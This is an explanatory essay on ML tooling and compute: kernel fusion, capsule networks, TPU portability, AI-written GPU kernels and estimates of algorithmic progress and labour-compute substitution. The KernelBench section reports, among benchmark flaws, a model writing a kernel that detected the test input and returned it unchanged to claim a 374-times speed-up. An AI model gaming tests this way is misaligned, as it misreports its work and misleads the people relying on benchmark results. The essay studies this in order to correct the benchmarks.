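Suppose that a framework has no kernel for squash. The researcher then builds it from operations that do have kernels, and the GPU runs them one after another. Each kernel reads its input from the GPU's large, slow main memory and writes its result back there for the next one. In the network that Nair and Jiang studied, one layer has 1,152 capsules of eight numbers each, or 9,216 numbers per image. A straightforward version of squash moves this much data:

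| Kernel | Numbers read | Numbers written |
|---|---|---|
| Square every number | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| Add up the eight squares in each capsule | 9,216 | 1,152 |
| Take the square root of each sum, which gives the length | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Add 1 to each sum | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Divide each length by the result | 2,304 | 1,152 |
| Multiply each capsule's vector by its quotient | 10,368 | 9,216 |

In total, the six kernels read and write 56,448 numbers. A single kernel for squash would read 9,216 numbers, do all six steps in the chip's small, fast memory and write 9,216, for a total of 18,432. The arithmetic is so simple that memory traffic takes nearly all the time, so six kernels take about three times as long as one. Each kernel also takes a fixed amount of time to start, and on small tables the six starts can take longer than the work. Merging several steps into one kernel is called fusion.

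A researcher could write the fused kernel herself, but the details matter a lot. She has to cut the tables into tiles that fit in fast memory, and tiles that are too small or too large slow the kernel down. She also has to choose the order in which to store the numbers in memory. Nair and Jiang tried all 24 possible orders for one four-dimensional table. Training needs a second kernel for the backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights.

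### Capsule networks on accelerators

In a capsule network, routing by agreement is harder than squash. Capsules for parts of an object predict the vectors of capsules for the whole. A capsule that has detected a nose multiplies its vector by a small matrix to predict where the face is, and a capsule that has detected a mouth does the same. If the two predictions agree, the network gives both more weight, then repeats the comparison. In Nair and Jiang's network, 1,152 capsules each make ten predictions, so each image requires 11,520 small multiplications, while a GPU would do best with a few large ones.

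In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Barham and Isard described trying to run a convolutional capsule network. It ran reasonably well on CPUs, but they found no good way to run it on GPUs or TPUs. According to a later survey, *Learning with Capsules* (2022), their capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of their ordinary convolutional network and had a sixteenth as many weights. But it was significantly slower in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

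They turned to compilers that generate kernels automatically, such as PlaidML. *Tensor Comprehensions* (Vasilache, Zinenko and colleagues, 2018) had introduced another, which takes a short mathematical formula and searches for a fast way to compute it. Such tools handled only small fragments of code. On an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, an hour's search produced a kernel eight times slower than the best available. Tensor Comprehensions did better on capsules, beating a hand-tuned kernel after about 17 minutes. But that is a long wait for one operation among many, particularly for someone who changes the design several times a day. The best practical solution was to rebuild the capsule layer from operations the frameworks already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

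Barham and Isard concluded that researchers hit a "performance cliff" as soon as they try a calculation that nobody has yet identified as important. They explained that the cliff persists because designers of the languages used to describe models have to match them to existing kernels, while kernel writers see no reason to support features that no language uses. Both groups are acting sensibly, so neither moves first. *Flashlight* (2022), which introduced a small framework for unusual experiments, adds that researchers may dismiss an approach because it seems to need too much computation, when the framework is causing the excess.

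This was a position paper based mainly on one kind of network, and work by Nair and Jiang, then at Princeton, suggests that some of the slowness was avoidable. They made the most popular PyTorch version of the original capsule network more efficient and added kernels from Tensor Comprehensions. Training became 2.2 times as fast, and running the trained network became 3.8 times as fast. Some of the improvements needed no new kernels, such as replacing eight separate convolutions with one larger one. They also found that several public implementations computed the wrong thing. However, the Tensor Comprehensions compiler hung on one of the operations they most wanted to speed up, and it could not express the backward pass of a convolution.

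Compilers have improved a lot since then. Triton, a language from 2019 for writing GPU kernels, handles much of the memory management and scheduling for the programmer. PyTorch 2, released in 2023, can fuse chains of simple operations automatically and would usually turn the six steps of squash into one or two kernels. A later addition called FlexAttention does the same for many variants of attention, including sparse ones. These tools help most with ideas that resemble what people already do.

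### Moving to a different chip

A researcher might also escape a poor fit by keeping her program and changing the chip. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) measured how well this worked for three frameworks that were said to run on both GPUs and TPUs. (Hooker is a co-author, so this is not an independent check on her theory.) For each framework, the team took the 20 functions that appeared most often in a large collection of public code, plus a random sample of others from the most common to the rarest. That left 63 to 65 functions per framework. They ran each framework's own tests for those functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU.

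| Framework | Functions that failed some or all tests on GPU | The same on TPU | Functions slower on TPU than on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 2.11 | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch 1.12 | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX 0.4.8 | 2% | 3% | 8% |

In TensorFlow and JAX, more than 60% of the failures occurred because nobody had written a kernel for that operation or kind of input on that chip. More than 30% of PyTorch's failures involved number formats that the chip didn't support. TPUs also use a less precise number format, which accounted for about a fifth of the failures in TensorFlow and PyTorch. The remaining tests ran out of memory, accessed memory in a way the chip didn't allow, or took longer than 15 minutes. Popular functions were no more reliable than obscure ones. On TPUs, 46% of PyTorch's twenty most used functions failed.

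Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The worst case was a sorting function, which took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. Two-dimensional convolution, which accounts for much of the computing time in image networks, took only 1.5 times as long. The slowdown was small for a standard operation that matters commercially and very large for some others, much as the selection claim would predict.

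These figures probably exaggerate the trouble a researcher would have had. The tests were tiny, so setup such as compiling the function and copying data to the chip could take far longer than the calculation. A training run does many of these steps once and then continues for days, a difference Mince and colleagues acknowledge. They also forced every test to run on a single device, although real programs leave some functions, such as those that load data, to the CPU. With 63 functions, the 44% failure rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

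The JAX row is the most informative. Google developed JAX with TPUs and their compiler, XLA, in mind, and it worked nearly as well on Nvidia's GPUs as on Google's own chips. PyTorch's support for XLA came later, in a separate library. Poor portability therefore resulted more from engineering priorities than from unavoidable differences between chips, and how hard it was to switch depended on the framework a researcher had started with. These results are for software from 2022 and early 2023. Failure rates at the time were almost the same on a newer and faster GPU, the A100, so any improvement since then has had to come from programmers.

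### Ideas that came with their own kernels

A sceptic can reply that none of this matters much, because a good enough idea attracts someone to write its kernel. The usual example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. Early implementations of attention stored the results of comparing tokens in a table, which they wrote to main memory and read back for the next step. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each table takes up 200 megabytes at two bytes per comparison, and one layer makes many of them. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in fast memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. It does somewhat more arithmetic but is several times faster, and its results are the same apart from rounding.

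Attention was already dominant when Dao's group wrote FlashAttention, five years after the transformer appeared. The kernel therefore shows only that an idea that has already caught on gets excellent kernels, which is uncontroversial. If anything, it added to tooling inertia, because any alternative now had to beat a much faster version of attention.

Mamba is a better test because it was new. It is a state-space model, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows with the length of the text rather than with its square. Earlier state-space models updated the summary by the same rule at every token, so they could use fast convolutions. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao made the rule depend on the token, which let the model keep some words and discard others. This improved the results but ruled out convolutions. So they wrote a kernel that holds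 the running summary in fast memory, and Mamba was fast enough for other researchers to adopt, often in hybrids with attention.

Mamba shows that a new idea can get its own kernel, but one of its inventors, Tri Dao, is also the lead author of FlashAttention, and few research groups include someone with that experience. Even Gu and Dao later adapted the idea to the chip, in Mamba-2 (2024), by restricting the update rule so that most of the calculation becomes matrix multiplication. A list of successes also can't prove the sceptic's case, because ideas that nobody wrote a kernel for rarely become well known enough to be counted.

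### Whether capsule networks deserved to fail

Capsule networks are the obvious candidate for such a loss. Early versions matched the best results on handwritten digits with fewer weights than comparable networks, and Hinton's reputation brought them attention. *Learning with Capsules* attributes their later struggles partly to tools and argues that nobody can properly test the idea at scale until frameworks and hardware improve.

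Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested capsule networks at a scale the tools could handle. If capsules work as intended, the connections between them should form a tree of parts and wholes that differs from image to image. No such tree appeared in any of the 121 versions they tested. In the middle layers, a capsule sent its output to nearly the same place whatever the image. Many capsules also stopped responding. In a network with 16 capsules per layer, an average of 5.9 were still active in the fourth layer, which the researchers attribute to the vanishing gradient. The best capsule network they could find in the literature correctly classified 60% of the images in ImageNet, a large standard collection, compared with about 90% for the best transformers and convolutional networks. This comparison is unfair to capsules, since the other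 models had far more engineering and compute behind them.

The poor results of routing in capsule networks are harder to blame on tools. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites a finding that every routing method then proposed did worse than routing at random or in equal shares. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) found that routing by agreement could make a network less robust to changes such as rotation, which it was meant to handle, and that simple convolutional networks did better. Slow kernels make such experiments take longer, but they don't make the central mechanism do worse than random routing. Capsule networks also received some specialized hardware design work. *CapsAcc*, by Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique, describes a chip designed to run trained capsule networks.

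The original capsule design seems to have failed mostly because of its own flaws, though poor tools probably reduced the number of alternatives that anyone tried. More remedies might have helped, since neural networks also suffered from vanishing gradients in the 1990s and recovered once people had fixed the problem. Some redesigns of capsules did help. *Learning with Capsules* estimates that a standard capsule network would need about two quadrillion weights to process images 512 pixels square, while a version that routes only between neighbouring capsules needs about 1.5 million and did well on medical scans. Part of the idea may have survived in attention, which also measures how well vectors agree and suits a GPU much better.

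### Kernels written by AI systems

If researchers stay on the standard stack because too few people can write kernels, AI systems that write them could change that. The usual test is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which contains 250 PyTorch tasks, made up of 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete networks. A model has to replace each with a faster kernel that gives the same output. A summary of the paper in *AutoSci* (2026) reports that in early results the best models matched PyTorch's speed with a correct kernel on fewer than 20% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded on 36% of the chains at the first attempt and on 72% after ten rounds of revision with feedback.

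METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in early 2025 that the best model it tested achieved an average speed-up of 1.8 times on KernelBench tasks when given some supporting software. Later work on the benchmark has shown that such averages easily mislead. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes an AI system whose developers thought it necessary to tighten the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and to time each kernel over 128 runs instead of 10.

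*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found two larger flaws in the original benchmark. Nvidia's recent GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, which PyTorch can use for ordinary numbers if the user changes one setting, with little loss of accuracy. The benchmark left this setting off, so a kernel could appear much faster just by switching the units on. The other flaw was that the test inputs were all positive. One task was the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test input and returned it unchanged, and this kernel passed with a reported speed-up of 374 times.

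Zhang and colleagues corrected the setting, added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs, and tried seven models in May 2026. GPT-5.5 did best. Its average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the old rules to 0.88 under the new ones, and the other models' averages ranged down to 0.47. GPT-5.5's results by type of task were:

| Task | Tasks solved correctly | Average speed relative to PyTorch | Tasks on which it beat PyTorch |
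|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 99% | 0.90 | 52% |
| Chains of operations | 99% | 0.85 | 65% |
| Complete networks | 96% | 0.92 | 32% |

The average is the least useful of these figures for someone with a new idea. A researcher can discard a slow kernel and keep PyTorch's, so the share of wins matters more. More importantly, the benchmark compares AI-written kernels with some of the most carefully tuned software in the field, whereas an unusual operation has no tuned kernel. If the researcher's only alternative is a chain of small kernels that takes three times as long as a good fused one, a kernel that runs at 0.88 of expert speed is still 2.6 times as fast as that chain. The high rate of correct answers is therefore the more encouraging result. She can also easily check a new kernel by comparing its output with the slow version's, as long as she includes awkward inputs.

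These tests are harder than real work in one way, because each model had five independent attempts at a task and could not measure its kernel and revise it, as a coding agent would. They are easier in other ways. KernelBench covers running a network but not training it, so it doesn't test kernels for the backward pass. GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory than PyTorch in 28% of cases, which could prevent a large model from fitting on the chip. Newer benchmarks, several of which *D2K-Bench* (2026) cites, also test database queries and whether agents' kernels work beyond the cases they were tuned on.

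AI coding agents therefore probably make it easier to leave the standard stack, at least for a researcher who needs one unusual kernel on an Nvidia GPU and can check the result. They should help more with new ideas, because kernels for established ones have less room to improve. KernelBench provides no comparable evidence for other makers' chips. Models have fewer examples to learn from for those chips, and much of the framework can be missing as well as a single kernel.

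## How much compute new algorithms need

A good kernel lets a researcher test an idea at the full speed of her chips, but she still needs the chips. According to the speed claim, compute, not ideas, limits how fast algorithms improve. That claim depends on how much compute was needed to develop the algorithms now in use. If small experiments were enough, a shortage of chips would be a poor explanation for slow progress.

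Algorithmic progress is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls to a quarter in a year, progress that year was fourfold. The definition covers anything that reduces this compute, including better training text, which most people wouldn't call an algorithm.

### Three times a year or sixty

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy fell about threefold each year. They also found that this reduction contributed less to the decade's improvement than the growth in compute did.

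Ho later tried another method with different colleagues. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that the score C depends on training compute F and on the quality of the model's algorithms and data, b:

C = k log F + b

When a company trains models of several sizes with the same recipe, they share the same b, so comparing them gives k, the gain in score from extra compute. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's rise through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute, F, by e^(0.297/k). The average k from three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

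That answer is very uncertain because k appears in an exponent and is estimated from only twelve models. The first Llama family alone implies progress by a factor of 5 a year, and Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range is from 1 to 50.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured performance by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. They estimated 3.5 times a year.

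*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, reports the highest figures. It measures how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match a level of capability that someone has already reached. Across different levels, the compute needed fell by a median of 16 times a year and a weighted average of about 60 times. Results for single levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. In the discussion of the paper, a critic took this spread as proof that the method was unreliable. The author replied that he didn't trust any particular number either, but that even the low results mostly exceeded the rate of 3 times a year he had believed before.

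Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 overview by Ho, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, though he warns that his guess may change from day to day.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Stated range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2 to 40 | Length of tasks completed |
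| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Combined test scores |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training, a personal guess |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 | Matching a level already reached, a personal guess |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, training a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model's compute total leaves out the large one's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's performance with 3% of the compute. The 2024 paper also covered only pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. It left out the later training that teaches models to reason at length, which Epoch AI estimates gave a one-off gain of roughly tenfold on some tests.

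Data is another source of disagreement. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that much of the gain comes from training text chosen to teach what people care about. He suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare data largely for AI companies, each take in around $1 billion a year.

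The statistics are weak as well. The 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, which Ho now calls clearly false. He reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that correcting this could make the rate up to nine times slower. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate than "several times a year".

### The experiments behind 36 innovations

None of these estimates shows how much compute researchers needed to make the progress. Barnett (2025) approached that question in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by listing 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best models with published designs when they appeared. For each innovation, he estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded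 hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform.

The totals differ enormously. The last column below converts some of them into time on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which fit in one server, assuming the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed and have enough memory.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original paper | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
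| Byte-pair encoding, a way to cut text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, on model size and amount of text | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction, which predicts several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 3.8 years |

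The experiments behind the transformer, the most important item on the list, would now take an afternoon. But research has become more expensive. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying cheaper chips.

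Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of these perform an existing calculation more efficiently without changing its result, so researchers didn't have to train a model to check that the model still learned. They still needed enough chips to test the method under realistic conditions. One technique for spreading a model over a cluster used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

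Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under each of two compute caps. One limited operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the other limited hardware to the equivalent of eight H100s. Each cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, favours restrictions on AI development, so this result does not suit his case.

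However, the result for eight H100s is probably too favourable. Barnett's table has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and ten of the other 13 used more than 10²² operations. The two caps also exclude different innovations, since some needed few operations but many chips. Only about a dozen of the 36 clearly pass both. Under a hardware cap, researchers could still run long experiments by using the same chips for longer, so having too few chips would mainly cause delay, as the speed claim predicts.

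If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ operations (excluding innovations that need almost none) and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow progress, although the largest models of 2025 used 10 to 100 times as much in training.

### What published experiments leave out

A published paper describes the experiments that worked and usually omits failed runs and early exploration. It also can't include later work by other people showing that the idea still helped in much larger models. Barnett's figures also leave out the earlier research each innovation built on and everything companies keep secret.

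The omissions could be very large. The experiments for all 36 innovations took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total, or 1.5% of the 10²⁶ needed to train a current leading model. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024, by Josh You of Epoch AI, implies that experiments took about nine times as much compute as final training runs. Whitfill and colleagues use the same ratio in one of their calculations. A laboratory with this ratio that trained one leading model would use 9 × 10²⁶ operations on experiments, 600 times the total for Barnett's list. Much of that would go to other work, such as teaching models to reason, and the ratio describes one company in one year. Even so, published experiments must be a small part of the total.

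But researchers may have used more compute than they needed, because people with plenty of chips have little reason to use less. If chips were scarce, they could run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones earlier and work on ideas that need less compute to try. Barnett therefore describes his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on what the innovations required. Since the two errors point in opposite directions, we can't tell from the list how much a shortage of compute would slow discovery.

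### Cheap to find, valuable at scale

Progress can depend on compute in two ways. An idea may take a lot of compute to discover, or it may take little compute to discover but help only in large models.

The Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide training compute between a bigger model and more text, took a lot of compute to discover. OpenAI's 2020 rule, named after its researcher Jared Kaplan, favoured bigger models. In 2022 DeepMind showed that the two should grow at the same rate, but it needed many training runs to do so, some of them large. Testing a new idea can also require large training runs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

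Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, reports an attempt to measure dependence on scale. His team at the University of Chicago trained a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, about a ninth of the full number, and added well-known improvements. They measured how much more compute the unimproved model would need to predict text equally well. Three improvements together were worth a factor of 3.5:

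- layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range;
- rotary embeddings, which tell the model where each token stands in the text;
- FlashAttention.

Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training.

Josephson contrasts this 3.5-fold gain with the transformer's gain of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. He suggests that innovations like the transformer account for perhaps 99% of the improvement so far. But his team tested only one model size, so the evidence that other innovations depend on scale comes from earlier literature. The comparison also mixes different benefits, because FlashAttention saves time rather than operations, and the test didn't measure memory.

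In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared a modern transformer, at several model sizes, with an older transformer that lacked most improvements made since 2017, and with an LSTM. LSTMs, which transformers replaced, read text one token at a time and update a memory as they go. On small models, all the improvements they tested, including the change from LSTM to transformer, together raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

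The gap between transformer and LSTM widened as the models grew. Prediction error, after subtracting the part that no model can remove, falls roughly as a power of training compute C. Suppose that it falls as C^(−α) for an LSTM and as C^(−β) for a transformer. The LSTM then needs more compute to reach the same error, by a factor proportional to

C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the LSTM's compute. If α and β are equal, the transformer's advantage is the same at every size. If β is larger, the advantage grows with compute even if nobody invents anything. Changing from the older transformer to the modern one hardly affected the exponent, but changing from an LSTM did.

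Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023. At that scale, the early transformer gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of that total. With only 10¹⁶ training operations, the total gain might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

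The measured rate of progress depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token and roughly doubles compute efficiency. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

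These results require a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the levels of interest. LSTMs have also been tuned less than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap between them. The two large changes still dominated when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25%. Their total is less stable, since Epoch AI quotes a figure of more than 20,000 from an earlier version of the analysis, at a somewhat higher level of compute.

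If the broad finding is right, much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. That supports the speed claim in one sense, because larger training runs made the algorithms more valuable, but it gives much less support to the idea that a shortage of compute prevents discovery. Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, but his main example is the transformer, whose original experiments used little. Even at around 10¹⁵ operations, the modern transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM. Researchers could see without a large machine that it was better, though not how much better it would become. They may also have discarded ideas that did badly in small experiments but would have worked well at larger scale.

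### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had limited access to the best chips because of American export controls. Its V3 model still ranked among the leading models after a final training run of 2.788 million GPU-hours. The largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU-hours on more powerful chips. Josephson credits the saving to multi-head latent attention, a mixture-of-experts design and less precise numbers for part of the arithmetic.

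He concludes that better algorithms can partly make up for scarce hardware, but that the most useful ones in this case work best in large models. He therefore expects export controls to slow progress by making such algorithms harder to find and test, whereas Barnett expects the controls to have little effect.

According to Barnett's figures, DeepSeek's published experiments on latent attention used 1.56 × 10²³ operations, almost 4,000 times as many as the original work on the transformer. That would take eight H100s a year and a half, or a thousand of them four and a half days. DeepSeek had less compute than its American rivals but far more than most universities. Its success shows that a laboratory can develop important methods with far fewer chips than the best-supplied laboratories have, but not that it could do so with only a few.

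### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), thinks the standard estimates misleadingly suggest steady invention, though he says he is not an expert and has never trained a large language model. He estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

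His objection to Epoch AI's 2024 figure relies on Gundlach's results. If the transformer's advantage grows with size, the method records new progress each year as companies train larger transformers, even if the algorithm stays the same. A commenter answered that the data include many models of different sizes and dates, so the method should in principle be able to separate the effect of time from that of compute. The commenter conceded that the two are closely correlated in the data, which makes the results very noisy.

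Byrnes also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that progress was running at about four times a year in 2025. Over seven years, that rate would give a gain of 16,000 times, which Byrnes finds implausible. Amodei thought that progress had been slower in earlier years, but Byrnes believes that his account still implies a gain of at least 3,000 times. He suspects double counting. Suppose that a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys more chips, which makes communication between them harder, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. They have made the system 1.5 times as fast, but anyone who assumed that the extra chips would run at 60% has already counted that gain. The gains from such tuning are also limited, as they are when engineers tune a single kernel.

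As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might break down as follows:

| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Tuning for the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

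He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. One of the researchers behind Gundlach's paper added that its analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out later innovations, such as latent attention and the training of reasoning models. Byrnes also leaves out most of these, because he considers them important but hard to express as savings in compute. His low figure is therefore an estimate of only one kind of progress in AI.

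### If the growth of compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues treat dependence on compute as a premise and calculate what follows. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is experiment compute, λ is the return on it and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. (This β is unrelated to the exponent for transformers above.) Dividing by A shows that the percentage growth of A depends on E^λ/A^β. For that growth to stay steady, A^β has to keep pace with E^λ, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If experiment compute and training compute also grow together, then halving their growth rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

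They applied this to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the earlier trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the wait comes after compute growth slows. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

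The evidence for the model is partial. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon rises with training compute roughly as the model predicts. But those language models differ in training compute, not in the compute that researchers spent on experiments, so this doesn't test the assumption about algorithms. The forecast also assumes that the time horizon grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. But Ho and colleagues found that leading models' capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, although their method gives frequent false alarms. Epoch AI observes that capabilities then kept improving without much growth in training compute. These findings cast doubt on the forecast's calendar dates and on the strict link between compute and capability.

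The forecast can't serve as evidence for the speed claim because it assumes that claim. Its basic model leaves out research labour, so it rules out AI systems speeding up progress by doing research on a fixed supply of chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and find that halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. That calculation assumes a value for how easily labour can replace compute (the elasticity of substitution).

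## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce compute

Whitfill and colleagues had to assume a value for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute because nobody has measured it well. If σ is low, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips gains little from more researchers, or from AI systems that do researchers' work, and the speed claim is largely right. If σ is high, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

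### The production function

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. For compute K and labour L, the usual one in this debate is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where σ = 1/(1 − r)

Y is research output, the rate at which algorithms improve. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute at the starting point, where K, L and Y all equal 1. If a is 0.5, then 1% more compute at that point adds about 0.5% to output. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, because the exponent r is zero, but it approaches Y = K^a L^(1−a) as σ approaches 1.

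Suppose that a is 0.5 and a laboratory multiplies its labour by ten without buying more chips. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8 times what it was. More labour shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The first stays at 0.5, so output can never more than double, however many people the laboratory hires. If σ is 1, output grows by a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten. If σ is 2, it grows by a factor of 4.3.

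| σ | Output with labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

Economists call two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Adding labour while compute stays fixed runs into a ceiling on output only if the two are complements. But when labour doubles, the four rows are almost the same, and ordinary business data seldom contain larger changes. This makes σ hard to measure, even though it matters enormously when labour increases by much more.

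The ceiling also depends on a. If a company spends its research money sensibly, a equals the share that goes to compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that this share is between 59% and 75% at leading laboratories. If a is two-thirds, the ceiling for σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8, and ten times the labour at σ = 1 gives 2.2 times the output instead of 3.2.

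### Two estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They reasoned that a company trying to get its research done cheaply will use more compute per employee as chips become cheaper relative to wages. The strength of this response reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

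where w is the wage and p the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company multiplies its compute per employee by 2^σ. That is a factor of 1.4 if σ is 0.5, and a factor of 6 if σ is 2.58.

The second value is their main estimate, with a standard error of 0.34. It comes from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (The years they list for the four companies add up to 25, not 27.) Compute became much cheaper over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their costs, as happens when buyers can substitute one input for another.

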